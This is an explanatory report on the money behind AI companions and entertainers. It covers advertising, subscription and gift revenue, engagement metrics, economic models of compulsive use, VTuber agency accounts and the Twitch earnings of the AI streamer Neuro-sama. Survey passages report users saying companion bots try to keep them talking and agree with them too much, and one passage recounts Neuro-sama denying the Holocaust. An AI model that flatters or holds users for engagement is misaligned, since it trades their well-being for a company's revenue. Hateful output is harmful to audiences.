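# Economic incentives toward engagement-maximizing AI entertainers and companions

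## How characters earn money and how engagement is measured

An AI character is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that a company has given a lasting name, a personality and often a voice or an animated body. Some AI characters are entertainers that stream games, sing and answer an audience's chat, much like a VTuber, a streamer who appears as an animated avatar, usually with a person supplying the voice. Others are companions, which people return to for an ongoing private relationship such as friendship or romance. Both kinds cost money to run, and most ways to recover that money bring in more when people use the character more. Engagement means measured use, such as days active, messages sent or minutes spent. Engagement maximization means choosing how a product behaves in order to raise that measure, whether or not users end up better off. How profitable this is depends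 on the company's sources of income and the cost of each hour of conversation.

Using AI for companionship is common, though how common depends on the definition. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% had used AI as a companion, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts the figure at 27% of American adults who use the internet, but that includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months. Of that group, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of online adults. In the same group, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around characters, so a good deal of companionship happens on general assistants.

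Companion apps are a small, crowded market. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) counts 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025. According to Appfigures data in Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025), users spent $82 million in these apps in the first half of 2025, and the top tenth of apps took 89% of the revenue. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected more than $4 billion of in-app revenue for all AI apps in the first half of 2026. The two revenue figures are a year apart, may be based on different classifications of apps, and exclude advertising revenue, so they support only an order-of-magnitude comparison.

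### Five sources of income

Advertising pays when someone sees an ad. A creator on YouTube earns when ads play on a video, or when a member of the ad-free Premium service watches it, according to YouTube's *Turn views into income*. YouTube passes on 55% of net revenue from ads on a video's own page and keeps 45%. New creators must first reach an engagement threshold, which YouTube has set at 8,000 watch hours in a year or 20 million views of Shorts (brief vertical videos) in 90 days. Companion apps can sell advertising too, and Talkie and its Chinese sister app Xingye depend on it heavily. Which user behaviour earns the most depends on where the app places its ads. HiWaifu, one of five popular apps that Rauh and colleagues audited, plays a full-screen video ad every time the user opens a chat screen, so ten short visits would bring in more than one long one. An app that put an ad after every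 twentieth message would instead profit from long conversations.

A subscriber pays on the renewal date, regardless of how much they have used the product since the last one. YouTube gives creators 70% of revenue from channel memberships. On Twitch, the live-streaming site, the streamer's share depends on points. Under the terms Tubefilter (2024) described, a streamer gets half of subscription revenue by default, 60% after three consecutive months with at least 100 points, and 70% from 300 points. Each subscriber is worth one point a month on the cheapest tier and six on the most expensive. Twitch (2024) also dropped a $100,000 cap on income at the 70% rate. Minton (2025) explained for the company that the points come from recurring subscriptions. Losing one subscriber can therefore cost a streamer far more than one fee. At a hypothetical price of $5, a streamer with 300 basic subscribers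 at the 70% rate earns $1,050 a month, while one with 299 at the 60% rate earns $897.

Companion apps mostly sell subscriptions through Apple's and Google's app stores, which for years kept 30% of a sale, or 15% from smaller developers.

Gifts and tips bring in money as soon as a viewer sends them. On YouTube, viewers can buy a Super Chat, a message that stands out in the live chat, and the company keeps 30%. On Twitch, viewers buy a currency called Bits and spend it on a channel. Minton (2026), in *Monetization for All*, announced that eligible streamers anywhere in the world could now receive Bits. Watch time alone produces no tips, so this income depends on moments that move someone to pay, such as a reply to the donor by name.

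In-app purchases are one-off sales inside an app, often of a private currency that users exchange for pictures, outfits or extra messages. The company is paid when the user buys the currency, and the app store takes its commission on the same terms as for a subscription. Linky, another app in the audit by Rauh and colleagues, offers daily tasks alongside its characters, as well as a game centre that includes slot-machine games.

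Of the ways characters earn money, merchandise and licensing are the least directly tied to hours of use. A fan buys a figurine or a concert ticket, or another company pays a fee or royalty to put the character on its own product. The streaming platform takes a share only if the sale goes through it, though manufacturers and retailers also take theirs. VTuber agencies earn much of their revenue this way, so their streams serve partly as advertisements for the characters.

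### The usual measures

Companies track several measures. Daily and monthly active users are the accounts or devices that use a product at least once in a day or a month. According to Sensor Tower, ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly active users in May 2026. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time, and churn is the share who stop. Session length is the time between opening the product and leaving it. Revenue per user is total revenue divided by active users. Sensor Tower estimated that US revenue per user for the mobile app of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, rose from under $0.50 in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026. Lifetime value is what a company expects to earn from a user before they leave. If churn is steady, it equals monthly revenue per user divided by monthly churn, although many companies subtract costs first.

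These measures can rank the same products differently. Here are two invented companion apps, whose users open them at most once a day:

| Measure | Daybook | Nightcall |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Daily active users | 500 | 100 |
| Session length | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Total use per day | 5,000 minutes | 6,000 minutes |
| Retention after a month | 90% | 60% |
| Revenue per user per month | $1.00 | $3.00 |
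| Lifetime value | $10.00 | $7.50 |

A manager who watches minutes or monthly revenue would want to build Nightcall, while one who watches retention or lifetime value would prefer Daybook, whose users stay for ten months on average, compared with two and a half for Nightcall. The choice of measure shapes the product because companies run A/B tests, in which they show two versions to randomly chosen groups and keep the one that does better on that measure. Some companies, including the maker of the companion app Chai, have also used signals of this kind to train reward models, which score a character's possible replies.

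### What an extra hour is worth

A simple formula brings the sources of income together. For one user in one month:

profit = (a × h) + (S × r) + G − (c × h)

Here h is hours of use, a is advertising income per hour, S is the subscription price after the store's commission, r is the chance that the user stays subscribed, and G is purchases and gifts. The last term is the inference cost, which is the cost of computing the character's replies, at c per hour. Both r and G may change with h. One more hour is profitable when its advertising income, plus whatever it adds to S × r and to G, exceeds c.

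The figures below are invented. The subscriber sees no ads and pays $8 a month after commission.

| One more hour from | Income | Inference cost | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free user with ads, small model | 6¢ | 2¢ | +4¢ |
| A free user with ads, large model | 6¢ | 10¢ | −4¢ |
| A subscriber, 11th hour of the month | 16¢ | 5¢ | +11¢ |
| A subscriber, 61st hour | 0.8¢ | 5¢ | −4.2¢ |
| A subscriber, 61st hour, who also buys currency | 7.8¢ | 5¢ | +2.8¢ |

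The eleventh hour of use is valuable because it raises this subscriber's chance of renewing from 80% to 82%. The sixty-first hour adds only a tenth of a point to a chance that has already reached 95%. The company makes $5.90 on a subscriber who uses 10 hours and $4.60 on one who uses 60, but it loses $2.32 on one who uses 200 and has a 96% chance of renewing. A company that relies on flat subscriptions thus has a reason to bring people back every month and, past some point, a reason to cap their messages. Purchases can reverse the incentive to cap. In the last row, each extra hour carries a 2% chance that the user buys a $5 pack of currency, of which the company keeps $3.50, and this makes the sixty-first hour profitable again.

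An entertainer generates one stream of speech for its whole audience, whereas a companion generates a separate conversation for every user. If an hour of the stream costs $2 to generate and 10,000 people watch, the cost is a fiftieth of a cent per viewer, and almost any income from an additional viewer is profit.

In practice a company cannot set the terms of the formula independently, because an ad that brings in money now may drive away a subscriber later. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) derives a cutoff for AI search and chat services, under which a company shows an ad only when its immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free reply. That value includes keeping the user and perhaps selling a subscription. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) also treats advertising, usage limits and subscription price as linked choices, and notes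 that inference prices have fallen sharply for models of comparable performance. If c dropped from 5 cents to half a cent, the subscriber's sixty-first hour would turn a small profit even without purchases, and the company would no longer have a reason to cap messages.

The effect of use on renewal is the least certain quantity. People who love a character both talk to it more and keep paying, so long hours and high retention can occur together even when the hours don't cause the retention. Only an experiment can show whether more use leads people to renew.

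### When use and benefit come apart

The formula has no term for whether the hour did the user any good. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why a company can be wrong to infer that people like what they spend time on, even if its only aim is to please them. In the paper's example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

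Their model divides a person into an impulsive self and a reflective self, which they call system 1 and system 2, and takes the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants. The person meets a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Each has an average value v to the reflective self, against a value W for the best other use of the time. After each item the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Separately, with probability p, the item hooks the impulsive self, and the person moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". A session then has two phases, a useful one that lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and a wasted one that lasts p/(1 − p), which gives:

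expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness increases session length (the first line) and reduces the person's benefit (the second). If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, then with no moreishness the person sees 10 items and gains 10 units of benefit. Raising p to 0.9 lengthens the session to 19 items but reduces the benefit to 1. If the company instead improved the content so that interest itself lasted for 19 items, the session would be the same length but the benefit would be 19. A company that sees only session length cannot tell these two changes apart.

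It can also keep moving in the harmful direction for a long time while engagement rises. In the example, engagement climbs until p reaches about 0.91, where the benefit hits zero and the person abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. They don't conclude that moreish content is inherently bad. When the more gripping items are also the more valuable ones, engagement and benefit rise together, but only up to a point.

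The model describes feeds of ready-made items that do not adapt to the user during a session. A companion's replies do adapt, so the model applies to chat only by analogy. It also assumes somewhat too much human foresight. In the model, the reflective self anticipates its own weakness and stays away if a visit would do more harm than good, so nobody who keeps coming back can expect to be worse off for it. Habit and poor self-knowledge would both weaken that protection, and experiments on social media have found evidence of both.

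*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment on the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. To test whether use is habit-forming, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour that participants cut from their use over three weeks. The group's use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, a difference of about 8%, so heavier use in one month leads to heavier use in the next.

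To test for self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues let another randomly chosen group set its own daily limits, which took effect the following day. Limits were optional, and 89% of the group set them. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and on average its members were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People without self-control problems would have no reason to pay for limits. From the two results and an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, compounded by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate is under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), which first reported the experiment, adds that people seemed inattentive to habit formation and only partly aware of their self-control problems.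 The model of Kleinberg and colleagues assumes considerably more foresight.

The sample was not representative of American adults, though reweighting it to match the population made the estimated effect larger. The economists also walked participants through setting their limits, and they expect that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. The 31% is an estimate for feeds and browsers in 2020, not for companions.

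But people often use what they value, and the same experiment supports this. If self-control problems explain 31% of use, people would have chosen to spend the other 69% of that time anyway. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at about $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. They compare this with estimates of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, of $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for a single platform. The gains from cutting back were also small. Reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the paid group, mostly through better concentration, and the gain in the group with limits was too small to distinguish from zero.

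Users of AI companions also report benefits. In the Elon University survey, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after an interaction, while 16% said they often or sometimes feel worse. Nearly two thirds would miss talking to AI about personal matters at least a bit. Yet 27% said that their bot at times wants to keep them talking, and 35% said that it agrees with them too much. These self-reports are weak evidence of lasting benefit, because people also enjoy impulsive choices that do them no lasting good.

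The link between using AI companions and well-being seems to depend on the purpose of the use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Overall, those who used it more intensively reported higher well-being. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, and this association was stronger among people who used the service intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. Purpose is hard to judge from the outside. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The direction of cause is also unclear. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to come for companionship, and the Gallup researchers, who found more loneliness among young people with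 AI friends, could not tell whether the loneliness came before or after the AI friendship.

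## VTuber agencies and the sale of merchandise and events

COVER and ANYCOLOR are Japanese VTuber agencies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. COVER runs hololive and its sister groups, which had 84 VTubers in March 2026. ANYCOLOR runs Nijisanji, which had 179 in April. People rather than AI perform these characters, but the agencies' financial accounts show how a character business works when most of its money comes from merchandise, events and licensing, the income least tied to hours of use.

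### Who owns the character and who gets paid

COVER owns the rights to its characters. According to its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2025), the company develops each character with outside artists and chooses performers by audition. It lends the performer the avatar, the motion-capture equipment that animates it, and the YouTube and X accounts. A performer who quits would normally leave the character and its subscribers behind. ANYCOLOR also owns its characters and engages performers under service contracts, according to the company-data site Envalith. Based on those contracts, the performers appear to be contractors rather than employees.

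Performers earn a share of what their characters bring in. COVER's *事業計画及び成長可能性に関する事項* (2026), a business plan for investors, lists the performer's share among the main costs of all four lines of business: streaming, events, merchandise and licensing. Performers therefore have the same incentive as the agency to turn viewers into buyers. ANYCOLOR's *2026年4月期 通期決算説明資料* (2026), its annual results presentation, groups performers' pay with platform commissions and manufacturing costs. Together these came to about 49% of revenue in the year to April 2026, so the performers' share must have been well below half.

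### From a free stream to a paid product

Many hololive performers go live three to seven times a week, according to COVER's president, Motoaki Tanigo, in Logmi Finance's *Full-Year Results for FY2026/3 and Future Management Policies*, a transcript of the company's May 2026 briefing. The streams are free, but viewers can buy a monthly channel membership, which comes with badges, emojis and members-only videos, or send a paid Super Chat. Fans also do some of the marketing by posting short clips from the streams, which COVER allows within limits. By March 2025, the 200 most-viewed clip channels had drawn more than 8.4 billion views. The company argues that regular contact with fans gives VTubers an advantage over anime and game characters, which take a long time and a lot of money to launch.

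Fans celebrate a character's birthday and debut anniversary, and the agency sells special merchandise for each. COVER makes these goods only after fans order them. Its finance chief, Yosuke Kaneko, said in Logmi Finance's *FY2026/3 Q3*, the transcript of the previous briefing, that the online shop used to rely mainly on such limited-time sales. Around 2023 COVER began to keep more items permanently in stock, but it forecast demand badly, and in the year to March 2026 it took a 1.8 billion yen charge for slow-selling goods. ANYCOLOR ran 203 merchandise campaigns in its latest year, some for individual VTubers and some for Nijisanji as a whole.

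A concert can earn money from tickets for the hall or the online broadcast, goods sold at the venue and later sales of the recording. ANYCOLOR sold 632,000 viewing tickets in the year to April 2026, 39% more than the year before. Agencies also earn money outside streams by licensing their characters. Some licensing deals need none of the performer's time, and COVER says they are often more profitable for that reason.

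### The revenue split

The figures below are in billions of yen, with each line's share of revenue in brackets. At the April 2026 rate of about 159 yen to the dollar, COVER's annual revenue was roughly $310 million and ANYCOLOR's $350 million. COVER's numbers come from its annual results presentation, *2026年3月期 決算説明資料* (2026).

| Source of revenue | COVER, year to March 2026 | COVER, January–March 2026 | ANYCOLOR, year to April 2026 | ANYCOLOR, February–April 2026 |
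|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchandise ("commerce" at ANYCOLOR) | 23.7 (48%) | 5.4 (37%) | 38.1 (68%) | 10.4 (76%) |
| Concerts and events | 9.2 (19%) | 4.9 (33%) | 4.1 (7%) | 0.1 (1%) |
| Streaming | 9.1 (19%) | 2.2 (15%) | 5.6 (10%) | 1.4 (10%) |
| Licensing and promotion | 7.2 (15%) | 2.2 (15%) | 7.9 (14%) | 1.8 (13%) |
| Total | 49.3 | 14.6 | 55.7 | 13.7 |

COVER counts concert recordings and goods sold at events as event revenue, while ANYCOLOR counts concert Blu-rays as commerce revenue. This accounting difference explains part of the gap between their merchandise revenues. Quarterly results also vary with the event schedule. COVER holds its largest festival in March, whereas ANYCOLOR staged only one encore show between February and April.

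More recent results are less detailed. ANYCOLOR's revenue for May to July 2026 was 16.6 billion yen, with 69% from commerce and 10% from events, according to Quartr's *ANYCOLOR (5032) investor relations material* (2026). COVER took in 12.2 billion yen from July to September, almost the same as a year earlier. Quartr's *COVER (5253) investor relations material* attributes growth in licensing to a new smartphone game, *hololive Dreams*, and reports declines in the other business lines.

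Streaming used to make up a larger share of both agencies' revenue. At COVER, the share fell from 38% in the year to March 2022 to 18.5% four years later, even though streaming revenue grew by about three quarters. At ANYCOLOR, it fell from 26% to 10% over roughly the same period.

### Attachment and watch time

An agency that earns less than a fifth of its revenue from streaming seems to gain most from fans who care enough to buy things, and rather little from extra hours of viewing. COVER reports about 700 million hours of viewing a year. Its streaming revenue works out to 13 yen, or about 8 cents, per hour watched, before YouTube's commission and the performer's share. Advertising alone must bring in less, since this figure includes memberships, Super Chats and music. COVER's total revenue works out to 70 yen per hour watched, and the other 57 yen depend mostly on what fans and corporate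 partners buy.

ANYCOLOR's results fit this reading well. In the year to April 2026, its commerce revenue rose by 37%, while views of its videos rose by 17%. Streaming revenue rose by 11%, although Super Chat income fell. The number of ANYCOLOR IDs, the accounts that fans use to buy goods and event tickets, rose by 21%, so commerce revenue per account grew by about 13%. The company gives higher spending per fan as one reason for its growth. Buyers are a minority of the audience. ANYCOLOR estimates from a survey it commissioned in 2025 that 15% of people in Japan aged 15 to 39 have watched Nijisanji and 5% have an account.

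Buyers and viewers are also different people to some extent. Women hold 71% of the accounts whose owner's sex is known, but they account for only 46% of viewing time on YouTube. An agency that chose performers and programmes to maximize watch time would thus cater to a noticeably different audience from one that maximized merchandise sales. (An account isn't a purchase, so this is only a rough guide to who spends the money.)

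COVER's merchandise revenue rose by 16% in the year to March 2026, while its monthly audience shrank by 1%. Much of the growth came from a trading card game, which sold about 21 million packs, up from 10 million, and brought in about 7.2 billion yen, or 30% of merchandise revenue. COVER's online shop, where fans buy goods directly, shipped 20% fewer items. Some of the people who buy cards may like the game more than any particular performer, so the rise in revenue does not necessarily mean that devoted fans spent more.

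Streams also matter more to the business than their share of revenue suggests. Merchandise has to be manufactured, so its share of profit may be smaller than its share of revenue, and most fans first get attached through streams. Kaneko told investors he doubts COVER can expand much over the medium to long term unless its performers keep people engaged and new fans keep arriving. The agencies therefore need watch time, mainly to find and keep customers. An extra hour of viewing by someone who already buys every birthday set is worth little to them unless it leads to another purchase.

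The business can still harm fans. Birthday sets appeal to fans because of a parasocial relationship, the one-sided bond that an audience member feels with a performer or character, so an agency that depends on merchandise sales has a reason to deepen that bond. ANYCOLOR says it aims to use streaming and events to expand its fan community and increase fans' enthusiasm.

### When performers leave

An agency that depends on fans' attachment to its performers suffers when performers leave. COVER's roster shrank from 89 VTubers to 84 in the year to March 2026. In the last quarter of that year, streaming revenue fell 17% from a year earlier and merchandise revenue fell 13.5%. COVER attributes the weakness in streaming and online sales to changes in its line-up and in the fan community, and Tanigo also mentioned American tariffs.

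COVER has not said how much each cause contributed, and they are hard to separate. An analyst at the earlier briefing pointed out that a VTuber who left in December had complained that their workload improved less than expected. Tanigo replied that the problems began well before the announcement and that COVER was making progress on them, though he admitted that the company still made errors. In May he blamed the mood among fans partly on mistakes across 19 departments and a weak response to online attacks on the company. Some fans may have stopped spending because a favourite left, and others because they were angry with COVER.

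ANYCOLOR lost ten performers in its latest year, seven of them from its English-language branch, but its revenue still grew by 30%. Another 18 performers debuted that year. Those who debuted in the past four years brought in about a third of revenue, so the agency can replace people over time. Which performers leave matters more than how many, because the top 25 of its 179 VTubers account for about half of revenue.

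In March 2026 COVER announced that Hoshimachi Suisei, a hololive singer with 2.87 million YouTube subscribers, would run her solo music career through her own office while remaining in hololive. The company said it could absorb the effect on its results, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Investment in NERD Inc. and Conclusion of Joint Business Agreement* (2026). Kaneko put the effect at several hundred million yen, against forecast revenue of 51 billion yen. He expects other performers to take over some of her concert slots, and COVER will keep earning from the rights it owns. Owning the character limits an agency's loss when a star partly leaves, but a performer this popular still has enough bargaining power to renegotiate.

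Even when performers stay, the amount of work they can do limits an agency's growth. ANYCOLOR plans to be more disciplined about how often it uses its VTubers, which is one reason it forecasts revenue growth of only 0.6% to 7.8% for the current year. COVER, which expects an operating profit of 7 billion yen, is adding about 3.2 billion yen of spending, much of it on managers, content directors and studios, partly to lighten performers' workloads.

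### A character without a performer

The VTuber agencies COVER and ANYCOLOR plan to grow with human performers, although an AI character would not need rest, leave for a better offer or take a share of merchandise sales. COVER defines a VTuber as a flesh-and-blood creator who performs through an avatar. It is holding auditions in several languages and has set up a trainee programme, mekPark. ANYCOLOR expects new debuts to add 5 to 8 billion yen to annual revenue by the year to April 2029. Neither growth plan includes an AI performer, but this omission is not a stated policy against using one.

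One objection to replacing performers is that fans pay for the person. COVER says live conversation makes viewers feel close to the creator, and it is developing motion capture that shows a performer's emotions on the avatar's face in real time. Its weaker sales are consistent with this view. COVER owns its characters whoever performs them, so changes in the line-up should have done little damage if fans cared only about the character.

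But a departure also ends new streams, and sales might fall for that reason alone. An AI could restore the streams but not the person, and we cannot tell from COVER's figures which of the two fans were paying for. AI-run streamers such as Neuro-sama collect subscriptions and gifts, so some viewers will pay without a human performer. The game *hololive Dreams* shows that a character can earn more while streaming revenue falls. It helped raise COVER's operating profit for July to September by 74%. But the game features more than 50 existing performers and over 150 recorded songs, so it relies on fondness that people had already created. It is much weaker evidence that a company could create that fondness without them.

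An AI performer would remove only some of an agency's risks, even if fans accepted it. COVER lists scandals, public backlash, harassment and ill health among the things that could stop a VTuber's activities or drive away their fans. An AI does not fall ill, but it can say something offensive on a live stream, and fans can turn against its owner. COVER would also still depend on YouTube, which it names as a separate risk.

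An AI character would also bring a new risk, because its personality depends on a model that someone has to maintain. COVER protects itself today by having many popular performers, who seldom all leave or lose their appeal at the same time. An agency that ran 50 characters on one supplier's model would lose much of that protection, because a single update could change them all.

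## Neuro-sama and income from subscriptions and gifts

Neuro-sama is an AI VTuber that plays games, sings and banters with its audience on Twitch. Its maker, a British programmer known as Vedal, often appears beside it as a small turtle. For a few weeks in January 2026, the channel had more active subscribers than any human streamer, mostly because fans were buying subscriptions for one another. Neuro-sama is the best available test of whether an audience will pay for a character without a performer, since the big VTuber agencies rely on people. The test is imperfect because Vedal and other people supply part of the show.

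### Who controls the character

Vedal wrote the first version of Neuro-sama in 2018 as a program that played the rhythm game *osu!*. In December 2022 he relaunched it with a language model, a synthetic voice and the animated avatar of a young girl. In March 2023 he added Evil Neuro, which he presents as a twin sister with its own personality. According to Tubefilter's *It's happening*, Vedal built the system independently in C# and Python with the Unity game engine, and it does not run on ChatGPT. He has declined to explain how the language model works, so outsiders cannot tell whether he started from another developer's model or whether he trains it on signals such as chat activity or spending.

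Vedal decides how both characters behave, with plenty of advice from fans. He sets the filters on their speech and can switch them off. When a filter catches a reply, the voice says "filtered" instead. In "developer streams", he debugs the code in front of the audience and takes suggestions for changes. Tubefilter quotes a fan who describes Vedal's job as making Neuro-sama "better at trolling him nonstop". The same fan says each big upgrade to the characters' memory lets them keep a joke going for weeks.

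Mischievous, surprising replies attract viewers, but one bad enough to get the channel banned stops all of its Twitch income. Twitch banned Neuro-sama's channel for two weeks in January 2023 for "hateful conduct". Vedal said Twitch gave no specific reason, but many people pointed to a clip in which Neuro-sama denied the Holocaust. He had already tightened the filter and begun curating the training data by hand and moderating the chat.

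### Subscriptions, Bits and the Hype Train

A Twitch subscription is a monthly payment for perks such as badges and emotes, the small custom images people use in chat. The cheapest tier costs $5.99 on the US website, up from $4.99 before July 2024. Prices depend on the buyer's country, as Soundstripe's *Twitch Payouts* explains. Viewers can also buy subscriptions for others in the chat. A gifted subscription usually lasts a month unless somebody pays to continue it.

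Under Twitch's *An Update to Several Streamer Payout Programs* (2024), streamers receive the same share of revenue from gifted subscriptions as from subscriptions that people buy for themselves. But streamers qualify for the higher shares through recurring subscriptions, so a burst of one-month gifts probably does little to help them qualify.

Viewers can spend Bits, Twitch's own currency, on "cheers", which are paid chat messages. The streamer gets one cent per Bit, according to Twitch's announcement of Bits (Scarnewman, 2016). Streamlabs, which makes streaming software, says Twitch takes 40 cents per 100 Bits.

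The Hype Train turns this spending into a group game. It starts when a channel gets a surge of subscriptions and Bits. Viewers then have five minutes to spend enough to reach the next level, which restarts the timer, and each level costs more than the last (Iyer, 2025, *Vedal's AI VTuber Neuro-sama shatters Twitch Hype Train record again*). Contributors earn special emotes. According to StreamDatabase's *Current Hype Train Conductor*, the top two givers also get a "conductor" badge, which becomes a "former conductor" badge when others replace them.

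More than a third of viewer spending on Twitch goes toward Hype Trains, according to *New Ways to Turn Your Community's Participation into Earnings* (Minton, 2026). Twitch has tested rare versions that start at random and reward even viewers who gave nothing, and found that these can earn twice as much as a typical train. It also lets streamers design badges for big events, which viewers unlock with subscriptions or minutes watched. Minton reports that in testing, streamers who used these badges earned up to 50% more from gifted subscriptions on the first day of an event than on an average day that month. Twitch takes a cut of this spending, so it has a financial incentive to make giving exciting, whether the streamer is a human or an AI.

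### The records and what they paid

Neuro-sama's biggest hype trains have come during its annual "subathon", a birthday stream that starts on 19 December. Each new subscription adds time to a countdown clock, and the stream ends when the clock runs out.

| Date of the train | Level | Subscriptions | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 111 | 84,904 | 1,201,225 |
| 23 December 2025 | 123 | 118,989 | 1,000,073 |
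| 5 January 2026 | 126 | 126,273 | 1,194,921 |

All three set a new record for Twitch, but Neuro-sama had help. In January 2025 the makers of the game *Valorant* were adding one subscription for every five that a viewer gifted, and they supplied more than 18,000 of the total. Vedal was absent from the level 126 train, but a human VTuber, Camila, encouraged viewers to contribute by promising to "show feet" and to commission a new avatar for Neuro-sama.

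These totals allow a rough estimate of what the level 126 train paid Vedal:

| Step | Assumption | At a 50% share | At a 70% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126,273 subscriptions at $5.99 | All on the cheapest tier, at the US web price | $756,375 | $756,375 |
| Vedal's part of that | Twitch's default share, or its highest standard one | $378,188 | $529,463 |
| 1,194,921 Bits at 1¢ | All cheered directly to the channel | $11,949 | $11,949 |
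| Total before tax and costs | | $390,137 | $541,412 |

The higher share seems more likely, because about 300 recurring subscribers on the cheapest tier would be enough to qualify, and the channel had about 7,500 subscribers before the subathon, according to Spilled.gg's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions*. The assumed price is less certain, because Neuro-sama has many fans outside the United States. If fees and lower prices in other countries reduced the average to $4, the total would be about $264,000 to $366,000, though more expensive tiers would raise it.

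Whatever the revenue split, if every subscription cost the same, this train sold as many months of subscription as the channel's usual 7,500 subscribers would buy in nearly 17 months. Over the whole subathon, active subscriptions rose from about 7,500 to a peak of 343,215. The event lasted 22 days, so few gifts would have expired before it ended. At the US price, the roughly 336,000 extra subscriptions would have earned Vedal between $1.0 million and $1.4 million.

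### Why the counts disagree

News reports in early January gave very different numbers of active subscribers, though the two main reports both cited the tracking site TwitchTracker. Patterson (2026), in *An AI-powered VTuber is now the most popular Twitch streamer*, gave 162,459 on 2 January. Colombo (2026), in *An AI-powered VTuber has become the top Twitch streamer*, gave 296,482 on 6 January. The level 126 train happened between those dates, and its 126,273 subscriptions account for 94% of the difference. Some coverage of that train, including Tubefilter's, still used the older figure.

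Neuro-sama's channel was the most subscribed on Twitch at that moment, counting active subscriptions. It ranked third by all-time peak, behind the human streamers KaiCenat (1,112,947) and Evelone2004 (459,924), according to GameSpot's *This AI VTuber Just Beat A Huge Twitch Record*.

The lead was brief because about 158,000 of the first 162,000 subscriptions were gifts. By 26 January the human streamer Jynxzi was again the most-subscribed Twitch streamer, with 81,676 subscriptions (Horetski, 2026, *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer*). Neuro-sama's channel had therefore lost more than three quarters of its peak in little over two weeks. Expiring gifts don't fully explain such a fast fall, because one-month gifts from 5 January should have lasted into February. Outside trackers only estimate these numbers, and their highs and lows may be quite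 inaccurate.

The business continued after Neuro-sama lost the top spot. The Twitch channel has about a million followers, and another on the Chinese site Bilibili has 1.13 million. In mid-November 2026 Neuro-sama played the card game Uno with three guests, according to The Daily Superchat's *Neuro-sama Plays Uno With Amalee, Geega and Matarakan*. Neuro-sama and Evil Neuro each released a five-song record that month, and they have a concert in Hollywood scheduled for 19 December. Vedal also sells plush toys. His income is starting to resemble that of the agencies, with goods and events alongside the streams.

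### What the fans are paying for

*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen et al., 2025) surveyed 334 fans of Neuro-sama, interviewed 12 and analysed the chat from eight ordinary streams. Of the fans surveyed, 42% had paid, mostly on special occasions such as birthdays and collaborations. Of those who paid, 81% wanted to express affection for Neuro-sama and 77% wanted to support Vedal and his work. Many must have wanted both, so the survey cannot separate the appeal of the character from that of its creator.

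Paid messages seem to buy influence over the show. Ye and colleagues used a language model to classify these messages and found that 85% of those sent to Neuro-sama tried to steer the stream with a question, command or suggestion. Over half of those sent to two comparable human VTubers reacted to something the streamer had said or done. About 1.6% of the people chatting with Neuro-sama paid for a message, compared with 1.2% and 0.8% for the two humans.

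The researchers conclude that an AI VTuber has a steadier income than a human one. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every stream earns the same amount and approaches 1 when a single stream earns everything. It was 0.24 for Neuro-sama, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for the two human VTubers. But they deliberately excluded special events and counted only paid messages, which by the estimate above made up 2% to 3% of the income from the level 126 train. Once gifted subscriptions and the subathon are included, Neuro-sama's income looks extremely uneven.

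This gives Vedal good reason to create moments that fans want to take part in and remember, but rather little reason to stream for more hours, even though an AI never gets tired. *AI-Generated Streamer Neuro-sama Becomes Twitch's Most-Subscribed Channel* (Adler, 2026) describes the streams as continuous, but Vedal told an interviewer in 2023 that he had cut them from nine hours to two or three. He wanted to avoid boring or overwhelming viewers, and he needed time for maintenance.

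Fans' stated preferences fit this incentive. About 90% of surveyed fans said unpredictability was important in first attracting them, and 92% said the same of the fun between the AI and its community. Nearly all had found Neuro-sama through a video site's recommendations, so clips of surprising exchanges can also bring in new viewers. Fans also valued a stable personality, and 83% saw a coherent one in Neuro-sama's behaviour. One interviewee argued that an AI has an advantage here because it has no human performer who might break character.

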